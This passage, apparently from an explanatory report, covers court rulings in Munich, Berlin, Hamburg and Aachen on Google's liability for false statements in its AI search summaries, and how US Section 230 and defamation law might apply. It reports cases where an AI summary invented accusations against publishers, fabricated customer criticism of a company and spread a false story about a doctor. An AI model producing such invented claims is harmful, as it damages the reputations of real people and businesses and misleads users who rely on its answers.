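The court's best argument is that if Google were not responsible for the accusation against the publishers, nobody would be, because the linked websites had never made it. This argument is weaker when a summary repeats a false claim from a web page, because the victim can sue the page's author. But the court held Google responsible for some repeated claims too. Google had pointed to customer reviews containing similar complaints. The court found that Google had adopted the complaints by putting them in its own words, and that reviews by unknown users did not prove them true.

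The injunction threatens fines of up to €250,000 per violation. Google told Reuters that the case was about "specific and narrow errors" and that it would appeal (Foo, 2026, *Google on the hook for what its AI tells users, court rules*). It then settled before a higher court could rule, and according to Xataka, neither side would say whether the settlement included a payment.

### Other German courts and the United States

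Four days after the Munich judgment, LG Berlin II (2026) ruled for Google in a trademark case about AI summaries that directed users to cheap imitations of branded perfumes. The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable* says the Berlin court reached the opposite conclusion, but *KI Flash* (2026), by the law firm SKW Schwarz, compares the two cases and argues that they do not necessarily conflict. The Berlin summaries largely repeated the search results, and the court had to decide whether Google was using the trademarks to sell its own goods, which it was not.

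A Hamburg court had ruled in September 2025 on a case in which an overview invented customer criticism of a company and Google ignored the company's complaint. etailment's *Google-KI-Übersicht* (2026) reports that the court did not hold Google liable for every error, but required it to act once someone had shown that a statement was false. In September 2026, the court in Aachen followed the Munich reasoning and ordered Google to stop spreading the false story about the doctor. Google can still challenge that order.

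If liability begins with a complaint, a search company benefits most from handling complaints quickly and well. If it begins when the false answer appears, the company also has a reason to prevent errors that nobody has reported. Both approaches protect the reputations of people and companies, so they give Google little reason to correct an invented proverb. Search Engine Journal raises the possibility that a company could stop showing summaries about private individuals or small businesses, which would reduce its legal risk without improving its answers to other unusual queries.

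In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects online services from liability for information that someone else provides. Search Engine Journal reports that no American court has squarely decided whether this covers text written by a language model. The case for protection is stronger when a summary closely repeats a web page than when the model adds an accusation that no page contains.

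Even without that protection, an American defamation claim usually requires proof of fault, such as negligence, while the Munich injunction did not. A detailed complaint that the company received and rejected could help prove fault, so anyone reporting a false answer has reason to keep a copy of the complaint and the reply.
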